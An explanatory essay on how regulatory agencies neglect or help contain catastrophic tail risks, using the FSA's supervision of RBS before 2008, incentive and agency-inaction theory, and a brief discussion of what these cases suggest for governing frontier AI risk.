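# Historical cases of regulatory fields neglecting or helping to govern catastrophic risk, and what they suggest for AI policy

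## What does it mean for a regulatory field to neglect a catastrophic risk?

Governments regulate banks, nuclear plants, refineries and public health through specialised agencies. Most of their daily work concerns common, moderate harms, such as a mis-sold loan or an injured worker. They are usually also responsible for guarding against rare outcomes that would be far worse, such as the collapse of a banking system, a reactor meltdown or a pandemic. Some large agencies have done almost nothing about the worst outcome in their domain, while others have supplied the people and powers that helped to contain one.

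A regulatory field can be large and still pay little attention to a catastrophic risk, as British banking shows. Haldane and Madouros (2012) report in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, that fewer than 80 people supervised UK financial firms in 1979 and that the number rose almost forty-fold over the next three decades. In August 2007, well into that expansion, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, had six people supervising Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), according to its own inquiry into the bank's collapse, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). RBS failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5bn of equity to keep it operating.

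### A routine hazard and a rare one

A tail risk is an outcome that is unlikely in any one year but so harmful that it can make up most of the expected loss, meaning the average yearly loss over a very long run. The name refers to the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution, where extreme outcomes lie.

Suppose a country faces one hazard that kills 1,000 people every year and another that has a 0.5% chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Expected deaths from the rare hazard are 5,000 a year (0.005 × 1,000,000), five times the toll of the routine one. Yet the chance that the rare hazard kills nobody over ten years is about 95% (0.995¹⁰). An official who spends a ten-year career working only on the routine hazard will see 10,000 people die from it and will probably see nobody die from the rare one. Even over forty years, the chance that the rare hazard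 kills nobody is 82%.

Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.05%, ten years without one should lower her confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 49%. People who misjudge the routine hazard learn of their mistake from experience within a year or two, but a mistake about the rare one can remain uncorrected after everyone who made it has died.

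How officials should divide their effort depends on how easily each hazard can be reduced, as well as on expected deaths. A team that cuts the routine hazard by a tenth saves 100 lives a year. The same team would save as many on average by lowering the yearly chance of the rare hazard from 0.5% to 0.49%. If no available measure can achieve even that, the team should stay with the routine hazard.

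Real tail risks seldom come with a known probability. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay on how US agencies treat extreme dangers, Phillips-Robins (2022) considers the objection that nobody can responsibly put a number on them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that view of pandemics and nuclear annihilation, arguing that talk of probabilities is misleading in these cases and that people can only offer stories. Phillips-Robins replies, following Milton Friedman, that officials have to choose anyway, and that by choosing they act as if they had assigned a probability. This only partly answers the objection, since a choice reveals at most a rough range, but that is often enough to recognise neglect. In the example above, the rare hazard carries more expected deaths at any yearly chance over 0.1%, so an official who cannot tell 0.3% from 0.8% still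 knows which hazard is larger.

Writers also disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Phillips-Robins reserves "catastrophic risk" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and notes that legal scholars have also applied the term to terrorism and nuclear accidents. "Tail risk" has no such minimum. The outcome only has to be enormous compared with the ordinary losses in its field, and the loss may be financial. According to the FSA, the largest cost of the RBS failure came through the recession it contributed to.

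### Four signs of neglect

A broad regulatory field consists of the agencies, rules, staff and professionals that oversee a whole domain and deal mostly with frequent, moderate harms. In UK finance before 2008, for example, Parliament had made the Financial Services Authority (FSA) responsible both for the soundness of the largest banks (prudential regulation) and for how about 25,000 intermediaries treated their customers (conduct regulation).

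A regulatory field neglects a catastrophic risk when it gives that risk far less staff, authority, money or senior attention than the expected harm would justify. This gap is hard to observe because it depends on an estimate of the harm. Staff, legal authority, instruments and the time of senior officials are easier to check, often by an outsider and before anything has gone wrong.

Staff means the number of people who spend their working hours on the tail risk. Job titles can mislead: the six supervisors of RBS handled conduct as well as soundness, so counting all six overstates the attention the bank's solvency received.

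Legal authority matters because agencies mostly do what statutes tell them. According to Phillips-Robins, Congress explicitly requires around a third of US agency regulations, and most of the rest update earlier rules. A danger that no statute mentions therefore has few ways of getting onto an agency's agenda. An agency may have no duty to attend to the danger, or no power to stop a firm from creating it, though it can also use a missing power as an excuse for inaction. The FSA had no separate statutory objective for financial stability until 2010, and RBS did not need its approval to take over the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007, a purchase that badly weakened RBS. The FSA later conceded that it could arguably have blocked the takeover by other means.

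A regulator's instruments are the limits, tests and measurements it uses to act on a risk. Regulators can lack an instrument for a risk. RBS fell to a run on its liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets a bank uses to meet sudden withdrawals. Before the crisis, neither global nor European rules set a quantitative standard for liquidity. An instrument can also measure the wrong thing. The FSA's reviewers found no breach of the minimum capital requirement by RBS in the years they examined.

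Senior officials' time is the scarcest of the four. Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, and one of them concerned the prudential risks of banks. The minutes are not a full record, and board members later recalled discussing the subject informally, but the board's formal effort went mostly to other topics. The trade outlet Risk.net reported in *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* that the FSA's internal auditors had found similar problems in the supervision of Northern Rock, a smaller British bank that the government had to nationalise. There were too few supervisors, and senior managers were not engaged enough.

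The signs of neglect can conflict. In 2006 and 2007, the FSA's specialists in bank soundness spent much of their time checking the risk models that banks had built for Basel II, a new international agreement on capital. The FSA later judged that this work had done nothing significant to make RBS or any other major bank more resilient in the crisis. Anyone counting staff would have concluded that the FSA was attending to the tail risk, even though the work those staff were doing had little bearing on it.

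Hindsight also makes neglect harder to judge. When reviewers called the supervision of RBS under-resourced, they already knew that the bank had failed, and they were comparing the old team with the much larger one that the FSA had since assembled. A tally of board topics is better evidence because anyone with access to the papers could have produced the same count in 2007.

### Why total headcount shows none of them

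Part of the forty-fold rise in UK supervisors reflects a wider count. For the years before 1997, Haldane and Madouros counted banking supervisors at the Bank of England and the staff of the Securities and Investment Board, an earlier regulator. For the years after, they counted everyone at the FSA, so an employee who dealt with household insurance sales adds as much to the total as one who studied the funding of a global bank.

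If an agency grows from 1,000 staff to 3,000, and the number working on its tail risk grows from ten to fifteen, the effort on that risk rises by half while its share of staff falls from 1% to 0.5%. The growth in total staff overstates the improvement, and the falling share wrongly suggests a decline, since fifteen people can do more than ten. The useful comparison is between the fifteen and the number of staff that the risk would justify. Headcount also doesn't show what legal powers and instruments the agency has. All 3,000 staff could lack the power to refuse a dangerous merger.

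The length of a field's rulebook is also a poor measure of whether it neglects a catastrophic risk. The first Basel agreement on bank capital, in 1988, ran to 30 pages, and its 2004 successor ran to 347. The longer agreement let large banks calculate their own capital needs from detailed risk models. Haldane and Madouros tested whether this detail helped identify weak banks, using about 100 of the world's largest. The risk-weighted capital ratio at the end of 2006 did not distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived. The simpler ratio of capital to total assets did, and was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed. The risk-weighted ratio did better among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, so the finding does not count against detailed rules for every bank. But for the largest banks, whose failures are the most dangerous, a large increase in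 regulation had not visibly made it easier to identify the weak ones.

### Crowding out, shared neglect and enabling

How further growth affects a field's neglect of a catastrophic risk depends on the cause of that neglect. One cause is crowding out, which occurs when routine work takes staff, time or political attention that would otherwise have gone to the tail risk. At the FSA, the same supervisors covered both kinds of work, and a campaign called Treating Customers Fairly absorbed much of their time while the dangers to bank solvency were mounting. Where crowding out is the main cause, growth makes neglect worse whenever routine duties increase faster than the staff available to carry them out. A bigger budget can pay for more inspectors but adds little to the time available in board meetings and sessions of parliament, so crowding out should appear in how senior officials spend their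 time even at an agency that is hiring.

The claim that other regulatory work took resources from work on catastrophic risk is easy to make but hard to prove, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a tail-risk team stays small while a conduct department grows, the team has lost resources to the department only if the money or staff time would have gone to the team instead.

A field may instead show shared neglect, in which routine harms and tail risk both go under-regulated for the same reason, such as weak authority or industry influence. In 2005 and 2006, British ministers wanted a "light touch" from the Financial Services Authority, and its chairman reassured the prime minister that the team supervising HSBC, a giant bank, had only six staff. Under shared neglect, growth in the field leaves the tail risk unchanged unless it also removes the common cause. Cutting routine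 work would not help either, because routine work is not why the tail risk is neglected.

Crowding out is the more likely explanation if routine work was well resourced while work on the tail risk was not, and shared neglect is more likely if both were poorly resourced. The evidence on the FSA partly fits both explanations. Conduct issues dominated the board's agenda, but the teams supervising the biggest banks were, by later standards, tiny for any kind of work.

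Enabling is the opposite case, in which capacity built for routine regulation helps to detect, prevent or contain a catastrophe. A laboratory that analyses influenza samples every winter can use the same staff and machines to identify a new strain. In such cases, a field's growth reduces neglect of the tail risk even if nobody is hired to work on that risk, provided that the capacity transfers and arrives in time. Arriving in time is hard. From September 2007 the FSA turned its supervisors towards the crisis and collected much better data on liquidity, but by then banks that were already short of funds could do little about it.

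One agency can show all three relations at once, or move from one to another as its duties change.

### The question for AI policy

AI policy follows a similar pattern. Most of the work deals with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, or with industry growth or national security. Much less deals with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2022 Phillips-Robins knew of no public cost-benefit assessment by a US regulator that tried to value rules against misaligned general AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. AI policy is growing, and the historical cases offer evidence on whether more work on ethics, industry and national security reduces the neglect of catastrophic risk, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

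Government work on other AI issues could help or hinder the governance of catastrophic risk, and there are good reasons to expect either. An agency that investigates biased hiring software needs engineers, access to company records and the legal power to demand answers, and it could use all of these on a more dangerous system. Security officials who guard advanced models against theft gain expertise that would be useful in an AI emergency. But legislators have time for few technology bills, and passing one on abusive imagery may leave them feeling that they have dealt with AI. Ministries charged with promoting an industry tend to resist limits on it, and rivalry between states can make any restraint look like a concession. The two kinds of work may also have little effect on each other, because they draw on different specialists and budgets. Much depends on whether the new agencies gain powers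 over frontier AI developers or only add to the demands on the ministers and legislators who would have to grant such powers.

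## Why would a well-staffed agency leave a catastrophic risk unattended?

Officials can neglect a catastrophic risk without deciding that it is unimportant, because neither their career incentives nor the law gives them a reason to take it up. Phillips-Robins lists explanations from psychology, economics and political science, and thinks all of them probably have some merit. But the evidence varies considerably in quality, and much of it comes from settings other than regulatory agencies.

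### Work that earns credit and work that doesn't

An official who divides her week between routine inspections and disaster preparation can usually show results only for the inspections. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this, in which an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks much better than others. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

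In the model, the employer cannot observe the worker's effort directly, so he pays her a wage that rises with noisy signals of it. Effort is tiring, and in the main version of the model an hour is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on. Raising the reward for one task therefore leads her to spend fewer hours on the others.

The employer looks for the pay rates α that maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

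Here t is the effort the worker chooses to put into each task at those rates, B(t) is the benefit of the work and C(t) is its cost to her. The last term is the cost of making her income depend on luck, where r measures her dislike of risk and Σ measures the noise in the signals. A strong incentive attached to a very noisy signal makes this term large, so paying more for a badly measured task is expensive. The employer can instead pay less for the tasks he measures well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the incentive for any one task should weaken as competing tasks become harder to measure, and that the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance.

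Suppose a regulator rewards its officials only for visible results. An hour of routine work earns an official 1 point of credit toward her career. An hour of preparing for a catastrophe earns w points, but only if the disaster strikes while she is in post, which has a 5% chance. Her expected credit for preparation is therefore 0.05w points an hour, so if w is below 20, she does best by spending every hour on routine work. Even at w = 19, when preparation is worth 95% as much to her as routine work, she has no reason to spend any time on it, because every hour she switched would lower her expected credit.

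Her decision does not depend on what preparation is worth to the public. Even if an hour of preparation averted five times as much expected harm as an hour of inspections, she would still spend no time on it at w = 19. The threshold of 20 is probably too low. An official who dislikes gambling would want more than 20 points for a one-in-twenty chance. She would also get no credit for a disaster that her preparation prevented, because there would be no event to point to. If her work would prevent half of the possible disasters, the chance of a reward falls to 2.5% and the threshold rises to 40.

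The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their model comes from private firms. Electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when parts of a salesperson's performance are hard to measure. Franchise owners face strong financial incentives, while the managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay. Both patterns fit the idea that employers weaken incentives when they cannot measure everything they care about. But few regulators earn commissions, and in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a study of how US agencies set their agendas, Livermore (2022) observes that a bigger budget or mandate brings senior officials no straightforward financial gain. Officials' rewards would have to be promotion, reputation or freedom from blame, and the studies of sales staff and store managers are poor evidence on those. Some officials also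 care about preventing harm for its own sake, and for them time spent preparing has value even if no disaster comes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even when the two are equally able. If their model does apply to agencies, an agency could assign the tail risk to staff with no routine caseload. The head of the agency would still have to avoid reassigning them when routine work built up.

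### Agencies with several missions

An agency may have conflicting goals as well as tasks that are hard to measure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, governments reorganised the regulators involved, acting on a widely held belief that an agency will regulate badly if it also has another mission. Carrigan tested that belief on US federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?* (dissertation, 2012; book, 2017).

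His data came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the US government used to rate nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, he matched each programme to its agency and compared regulators that had other missions with more traditional regulators and with agencies that did not regulate. The regulators with several purposes performed worse. A follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies did worse the more programmes they had to balance. It attributed much of the problem to agencies having to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms, as when one office promotes an industry that another polices.

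Yet Carrigan does not conclude that governments should split such agencies up. Two missions can conflict while the work behind them still needs close coordination, which is harder when the staff are separated. A congressional hearing in March 2010 considered this problem at the US Federal Reserve, which both sets interest rates and supervises banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that contact with banks gave it data it needed for monetary policy. Critics answered that its focus on monetary policy left too little attention for supervision. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chairman's post to raise the standing of supervision there. It moved consumer protection into a new bureau, formally housed in the Federal Reserve but led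 by a presidential appointee.

Carrigan's study of the US offshore oil regulator also led him to stress pressure from politicians and the public, which can determine an agency's priorities even when its missions conflict. People may therefore blame a badly designed agency for a choice that elected officials made.

His ratings are a limited guide to how well agencies handle catastrophic risk. The Cato Institute's reviewer points out that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while destroying an industry, because the scores do not measure whether the regulation is worth having. They could also hide neglect, because a programme with no stated goal concerning a catastrophic risk can meet all its goals while ignoring that risk, and nothing would lower its score in a year without a disaster. The comparison is also observational, so the extra missions may not be what lowered the scores. Governments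 may give several missions to agencies whose work was already difficult.

The finding also doesn't show which mission loses when several compete. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* sets out a theory of how financial regulators choose. Legislators give them several goals without clearly ranking them, so the regulators rank the goals themselves, and the result depends on the agency's past choices, political control and turbulence in the economy. On this theory, a danger that builds up in calm years may gain priority only once the economy is in trouble. The FSA's late turn towards bank liquidity, in September 2007, fits that pattern.

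### Why prevention wins few votes

Agency heads answer to politicians, who gain little by preventing distant disasters. Phillips-Robins summarises the usual argument that voters will not reward a leader for spending money today to avert a disaster in fifty years, so a rational leader leaves the problem to a successor. Economists add that protection against pandemics or climate change is a public good. Whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so everyone has a reason to let others pay.

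Livermore argues that most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries or in later generations, and neither group can vote in the regulating country's elections. He gives the example of an asteroid strike with a yearly chance of one in a million. The chance of at least one strike is about 5% over 50,000 years but 0.0004% over a four-year term, so a politician is unlikely to lose office for ignoring the risk.

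Distance explains much less about a banking collapse or a refinery explosion, which could easily harm a government's own voters within a decade or two. Short memories may matter more in those cases. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines steadily. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. These householders are spending their own money to protect their own property, so neither elections nor free-riding can explain their behaviour. If voters think about public safety in the same way, prevention is popular only for a short period after each disaster.

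Voters sometimes punish governments for failing to prevent harm. Livermore cites the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as a case where officials faced harsh scrutiny for inaction. But this threat influences an official only if she expects to be in office when the disaster comes, the same problem as in the example of the points.

Agencies learn slowly from experience about rare disasters, since even ten years without one are little evidence that the risk is low. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. Livermore notes that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had given ample warning of the threat before COVID-19. In his view, the United States was unprepared partly because no competent agency was clearly responsible for building the capacity to respond.

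### A review process that waits for a proposal

Gaps in responsibility matter more because of how American agencies make rules. An agency chooses a subject, drafts a rule and analyses its costs and benefits. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews the analysis and may ask for changes. If someone sues, a court examines the same rule. Livermore points out that nobody in this process compares the proposal with the rules the agency chose not to write. If no agency proposes to regulate a danger, nobody has to analyse the harm of leaving it unregulated.

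The law makes inaction hard to challenge in other ways too. An agency must gather evidence and consult the public when it acts, but not when it does nothing. Courts can compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but plaintiffs face such a heavy burden that Livermore considers the provision nearly a dead letter. Anyone may petition an agency to regulate, though courts rarely interfere when it refuses. A standing executive order requires agencies to hold yearly meetings on their priorities, but according to Phillips-Robins it appears to have little practical effect.

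Livermore sees at least as much reason to worry about agency inaction as about excessive regulation, though he does not claim that agencies are always passive. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and mandates. If so, agencies would propose every rule they could, including rules on catastrophes, and reviewers would only need to remove the bad ones. Livermore doubts this because agency heads do not earn more when their budgets grow, and expansion brings controversy and congressional hearings. Some Trump administration appointees appeared to want their agencies to shrink. Industry lobbying can push either way, since an established company may welcome rules that burden its competitors but may also want freedom from rules altogether.

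Catastrophic risks are especially exposed to this problem because often no particular agency is responsible for them. The Environmental Protection Agency took the lead on climate change by interpreting the Clean Air Act to cover greenhouse gases. In 2022, Livermore found no agency with a comparable role on advanced AI or bioengineering.

Even when an agency proposes a rule to prevent a catastrophe, cost-benefit analysis may still count against it. Analysts give less weight to later harms. At a discount rate of 5% a year, they count a $1 trillion loss a century from now as about $7.6 billion today. Phillips-Robins adds that some of the climate models behind official estimates of the harm from carbon emissions leave out extreme outcomes, and that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Livermore accepts that the methods need work but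 thinks the procedure is the larger obstacle, because better methods cannot help with a rule nobody has proposed.

There is some evidence that reviewers can prompt action as well as restrain it. Under George W. Bush, the White House office sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular measures. One urged the Food and Drug Administration to proceed with trans fat labels on food. Livermore considers the letters a useful innovation but concedes that they may have diverted staff from more valuable work. They show that a central office can move a subject up an agency's agenda, though trans fats are a routine hazard and the agency was already considering the label.

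The review process has two weaknesses as a general explanation of neglect. It is American, so it cannot explain why Britain's FSA neglected the solvency of banks. Congress can also bypass it, and often does, by ordering an agency to regulate. When a catastrophic risk stays off an agency's agenda for decades, the lack of a statute ordering the agency to act may therefore be a more important cause than the design of the review.

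### Agencies that judge their own projects

Some agencies create dangers themselves. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) examines US agencies that decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. In 2000, Brookhaven, a Department of Energy laboratory, started up a particle collider that critics feared might produce a dangerous form of "strange matter", a particle of which could slowly convert the whole Earth. One risk model put the chance of creating such a particle at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the laboratory's reviewers considered a comfortable margin. They later lowered that upper bound to 1 in 100,000. Johnson notes that when federal agencies regulate private firms, they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

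A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to more than 700,000 expected deaths. That figure is a ceiling, because the model gave an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate, and serious commentators agreed that the true probability was small. Johnson argues that the laboratory should not have been the one to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

Johnson offers several reasons for distrusting such decisions. An agency's staff get the benefits of an experiment, while nearly all of the danger falls on other people. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can lead rational managers to accept too much risk. Career incentives can also encourage risk-taking, since a danger may stay hidden until the responsible manager has moved to another job. The investigators of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found that NASA's wish to avoid delays had compromised safety,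 and Johnson explains that the agency feared delays would help opponents who wanted to close the programme.

Scientific training does not remove these pressures. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton approved the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a University of Chicago football field, without telling the university's president. He later explained that the president would have had to say no, which would have been the wrong answer. Sunstein thinks experts are less prone than the public to errors about probability. Johnson, drawing on the legal scholar David Dana, replies that expertise reduces some biases only slightly and tends to increase overconfidence. Groups do not clearly make better judgements than individuals, either.

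Johnson limits his argument to agencies with a stake in the activity they are judging, and he accepts that agencies can protect the public well when they regulate others. His reasoning extends to a regulator that must also promote its industry, but it does not explain why an independent inspectorate would overlook a catastrophe. His main examples also cannot show that the agencies were wrong. The collider did not destroy the Earth, but that outcome is consistent with either a negligible risk or a small but unacceptable one.

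### When fear leads to too much regulation

Sunstein raises the opposite concern, that governments spend too much on remote dangers. He attributes this to probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Johnson uses the same term for a tendency to underweight uncertain losses. Sunstein acknowledges that neglecting probability can make people ignore real risks, but his main concern is excessive fear.

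In an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study that might harm them. When the harm was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When the harm was a short, painful electric shock, the median rose by less than half, from $7 to $10, for the same increase in probability.

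Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the disease, raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average from $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, the average rose from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the result is only weak evidence that the gruesome description made students less sensitive to the size of the risk. Other researchers found a larger effect when they compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes much less outrage. The difference in outrage affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

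These are mostly answers to hypothetical questions, and Sunstein expects markets to correct some of the errors. The answers also come from individuals, so applying them to governments requires a further argument. Sunstein argues that frightened citizens demand action and that a highly responsive democracy will turn their fear into law.

Overreaction and neglect can both come from people's tendency to sort dangers into safe and unsafe instead of weighing how likely they are. In insurance experiments, people will pay little or nothing for cover when the probability of a loss is below some level, and far more than the expected loss when it is above that level. In Sunstein's terms, a risk is either "off-screen" or "on-screen", and a risk that people ignore may be almost as large as one that alarms them. A single person may be sensible to ignore a one-in-500,000 risk of death, but a regulator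 responsible for 200 million people should expect 400 deaths from it.

Overregulation is therefore most likely when a danger is easy to picture and arouses dread, especially soon after an accident or attack. Neglect is most likely when a disaster has no precedent or happened so long ago that the memory has faded. Johnson observes that a collider destroying the planet is so unfamiliar, and so much like the plot of a bad film, that people find it hard to take seriously. A single disaster can move a danger from neglect to overregulation. An agency that struggled to get anyone to listen beforehand may have more political support a year later than it can use well.

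Alarm also changes what officials gain from working on a catastrophe. In the points example, preparation earned credit only if the disaster struck, but a frightened public gives credit immediately for any measure it can see. Officials then have good reason to work on the danger, but they may favour visible measures over effective ones, and their reward will shrink as the fear subsides.

The American system guards better against excessive fear than against neglect. Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis as a check on rules that would accomplish little, and courts have struck down rules whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits. In one case, banning asbestos shingles would have cost at least $72 million per life saved, by the Environmental Protection Agency's own figures. But these reviews began with a rule the agency had written, so they could not have corrected a failure to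 write one.

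## Why did bank supervisors miss the build-up to the 2008 crisis?

Before the 2008 banking crisis, Britain and the United States both had agencies whose job included keeping banks sound, with thousands of staff and a long rulebook. Their largest banks still came close to collapse at the same time. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault* reports that Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, privately told investigators that 12 of the 13 largest financial institutions had been at risk of failure within a two-week period in autumn 2008. The crisis therefore cannot be explained by the lack of a clearly responsible agency, as the neglect of some other catastrophic risks can.

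### How large the field had become

Until the late 1970s, about 30 people at the Bank of England informally supervised British banks. Haldane and Madouros found one UK regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011. The four American regulatory bodies they counted had about 4,500 staff in 1935 and about 18,500 by around 2010. Over that period, the number of regulators per American bank rose nine-fold, from one for every three banks to three for every bank, partly because the number of banks fell.

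| Measure | Early figure | Last figure before the crisis | Figure after the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the international capital rules | 30 (1988) | 347 (2004) | 616 (2010) |
| Columns in the return for US bank holding companies | 547 (1986) | 1,208 (1999) | 2,271 (2011) |
| Entries in UK bank returns | about 150 (1974) | none given | over 7,500 (2012) |
| UK finance workers per regulator | about 11,000 (1980) | none given | about 300 (2011) |

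The figures in the last column include increases made in response to the crisis, so they overstate what supervisors had in 2007. But the two series with a figure from the preceding decade had already grown a great deal by then.

Haldane and Madouros think this growth did harm because supervisors who had to monitor many small, rule-based risks overlooked the ones that could cause a bank to fail. George Blunden, a Bank of England official, had written when the first returns came in that the Bank might miss the wood for the trees. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from other professions, such as medicine, where doctors order unnecessary treatment for fear of litigation. Haldane and Madouros were also recommending an approach that the Bank was about to adopt, with more judgement and fewer rules.

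### What the rules measured

Bank rules focused on capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and can absorb losses. The international minimum was 8% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank needed less capital for assets that regulators considered safer. Under the first Basel agreement, a company loan had a weight of 100% and a residential mortgage 50%. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company and $4 for every $100 it lent as a mortgage.

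Securitisation could lower the requirement further. A bank pooled mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, and rating agencies often gave that tranche AAA, their highest grade. At a risk weight of 20%, a bank holding $100 of an AAA tranche needed only $1.60 of capital against it (100 × 0.20 × 0.08), which a 1.6% fall in the tranche's value would wipe out.

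The low weight was reasonable only if the lower tranches could absorb the losses, and regulators relied on the rating agencies to judge that. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, found in its January 2011 report that Moody's had used flawed computer models and faced pressure from the financial firms that paid for its ratings. RBS and other banks kept AAA tranches because they believed the tranches would not lose money. According to the FSA, regulators and respected economists shared that belief. RBS's investment bank lost £2.5bn on such products in 2007 and 2008.

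Large banks could base the capital they held against traded assets on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose. The 99% value at risk is the smallest loss that the portfolio has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Suppose two portfolios each have a 98% chance of losing nothing over the coming year. The first has a 2% chance of losing $10 million. The second has a 1.5% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion. The 99% value at risk is $10 million for both, because the chance of losing more than that is zero for the first portfolio and only 0.5% for the second.

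The first portfolio loses an average of $200,000 a year, and the second loses $5.15 million. In the worst 1% of cases, the average loss is $10 million for the first and $505 million for the second. If the second portfolio paid slightly more in ordinary years, a trader bound by a value-at-risk limit would have reason to choose it.

Past data may not reveal the difference either. The second portfolio has an 88% chance of going 25 years without the $1 billion loss. Haldane and Madouros reckon that a typical model of credit risk used 20 to 30 years of data, and that a model of market risk might use less than five. A large bank might have to estimate several million parameters from such short histories. The two also found, in a simulation with artificial share prices, that a simple model forecast better than the model that had generated the data, unless the forecaster had about 400 years of daily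 prices. The simulation is only illustrative, but it shows that a bank could learn little about extreme losses from the records it had.

The rules covered liquidity even less thoroughly. In 2003 the FSA acknowledged flaws in how it monitored bank liquidity, but in April 2004 it decided not to consult on changes, partly because it was giving priority to reforming capital rules. In this case, work on one aspect of bank soundness displaced work on another, and consumer issues were not involved.

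FSA reviewers measured RBS against the tougher international standards that followed the crisis. In August 2008 the bank would have held between 18% and 32% of the liquid assets those standards require. At the end of 2007 its best-quality capital would have been about 2% of risk-weighted assets, below the new minimum of 4.5%. Nobody could have made these calculations at the time, because the definitions date from 2010, but the results show how weak a bank could be while meeting the rules then in force.

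### Sound banks that fail together

Supervisors examined banks one at a time. In a speech in 2000, Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, contrasted this microprudential approach with a macroprudential one focused on the financial system as a whole. His colleague Claudio Borio developed the distinction in a 2003 paper. Both argued that a step that protects one bank can endanger all banks if they all take it at once.

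Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of the same assets, with $95 billion of debt and $5 billion of capital, and each tries to keep its capital at 5% of its assets. If the assets lose 2% of their value, each bank is left with $98 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital, or about 3%. To get back to 5%, it has to sell $38 billion of assets and use the money to repay debt. One bank might manage this without moving the price. Ten banks would have to sell $380 billion in total, which would push the price down. Even if they finished selling before the price fell again, a further 5% fall would cost each bank $3 billion on the $60 billion of assets it still owned, which is all the capital it had left.

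A supervisor who examined any one of these banks before the first fall would have found nothing wrong, even with twice the staff. To see the risk, she would have needed to know what the other nine banks owned and how they would react.

Short-term borrowing makes forced sales more likely, because lenders can refuse to renew their loans. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, RBS could borrow little except overnight, and then struggled to borrow even overnight. American investment banks had also financed much of their business with short-term loans. According to the Inquiry Commission, risks had become concentrated in a few large institutions, while officials believed that banks had spread them widely.

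Nobody at the FSA, including its board and the board's risk committee, was responsible for assessing dangers to the financial system as a whole. The FSA shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England under a written agreement, but its reviewers later found that the FSA's role was unclear.

### Whether a simpler measure would have helped

A supervisor can also ignore risk weights and look at the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. This simpler measure separated failed banks from survivors in Haldane and Madouros's test of about 100 large banks. Of these, 37 counted as failed, meaning they needed government intervention or went into resolution, the official process for handling a failing bank.

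When the analysis included both measures, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure. Each extra percentage point in a bank's leverage ratio was associated with roughly 30% lower odds of failing. The ratio still predicted failure when the analysis also accounted for economic growth and the level of credit in each bank's home country.

A supervisor using the leverage ratio would still have misjudged many banks. In a subset of 45 banks, it scored 0.18 on a measure of fit where 1 is a perfect fit, while the risk-weighted ratio scored 0.02. Haldane and Madouros ran the comparison after the crisis, when they knew which banks had failed, and described the research as preliminary.

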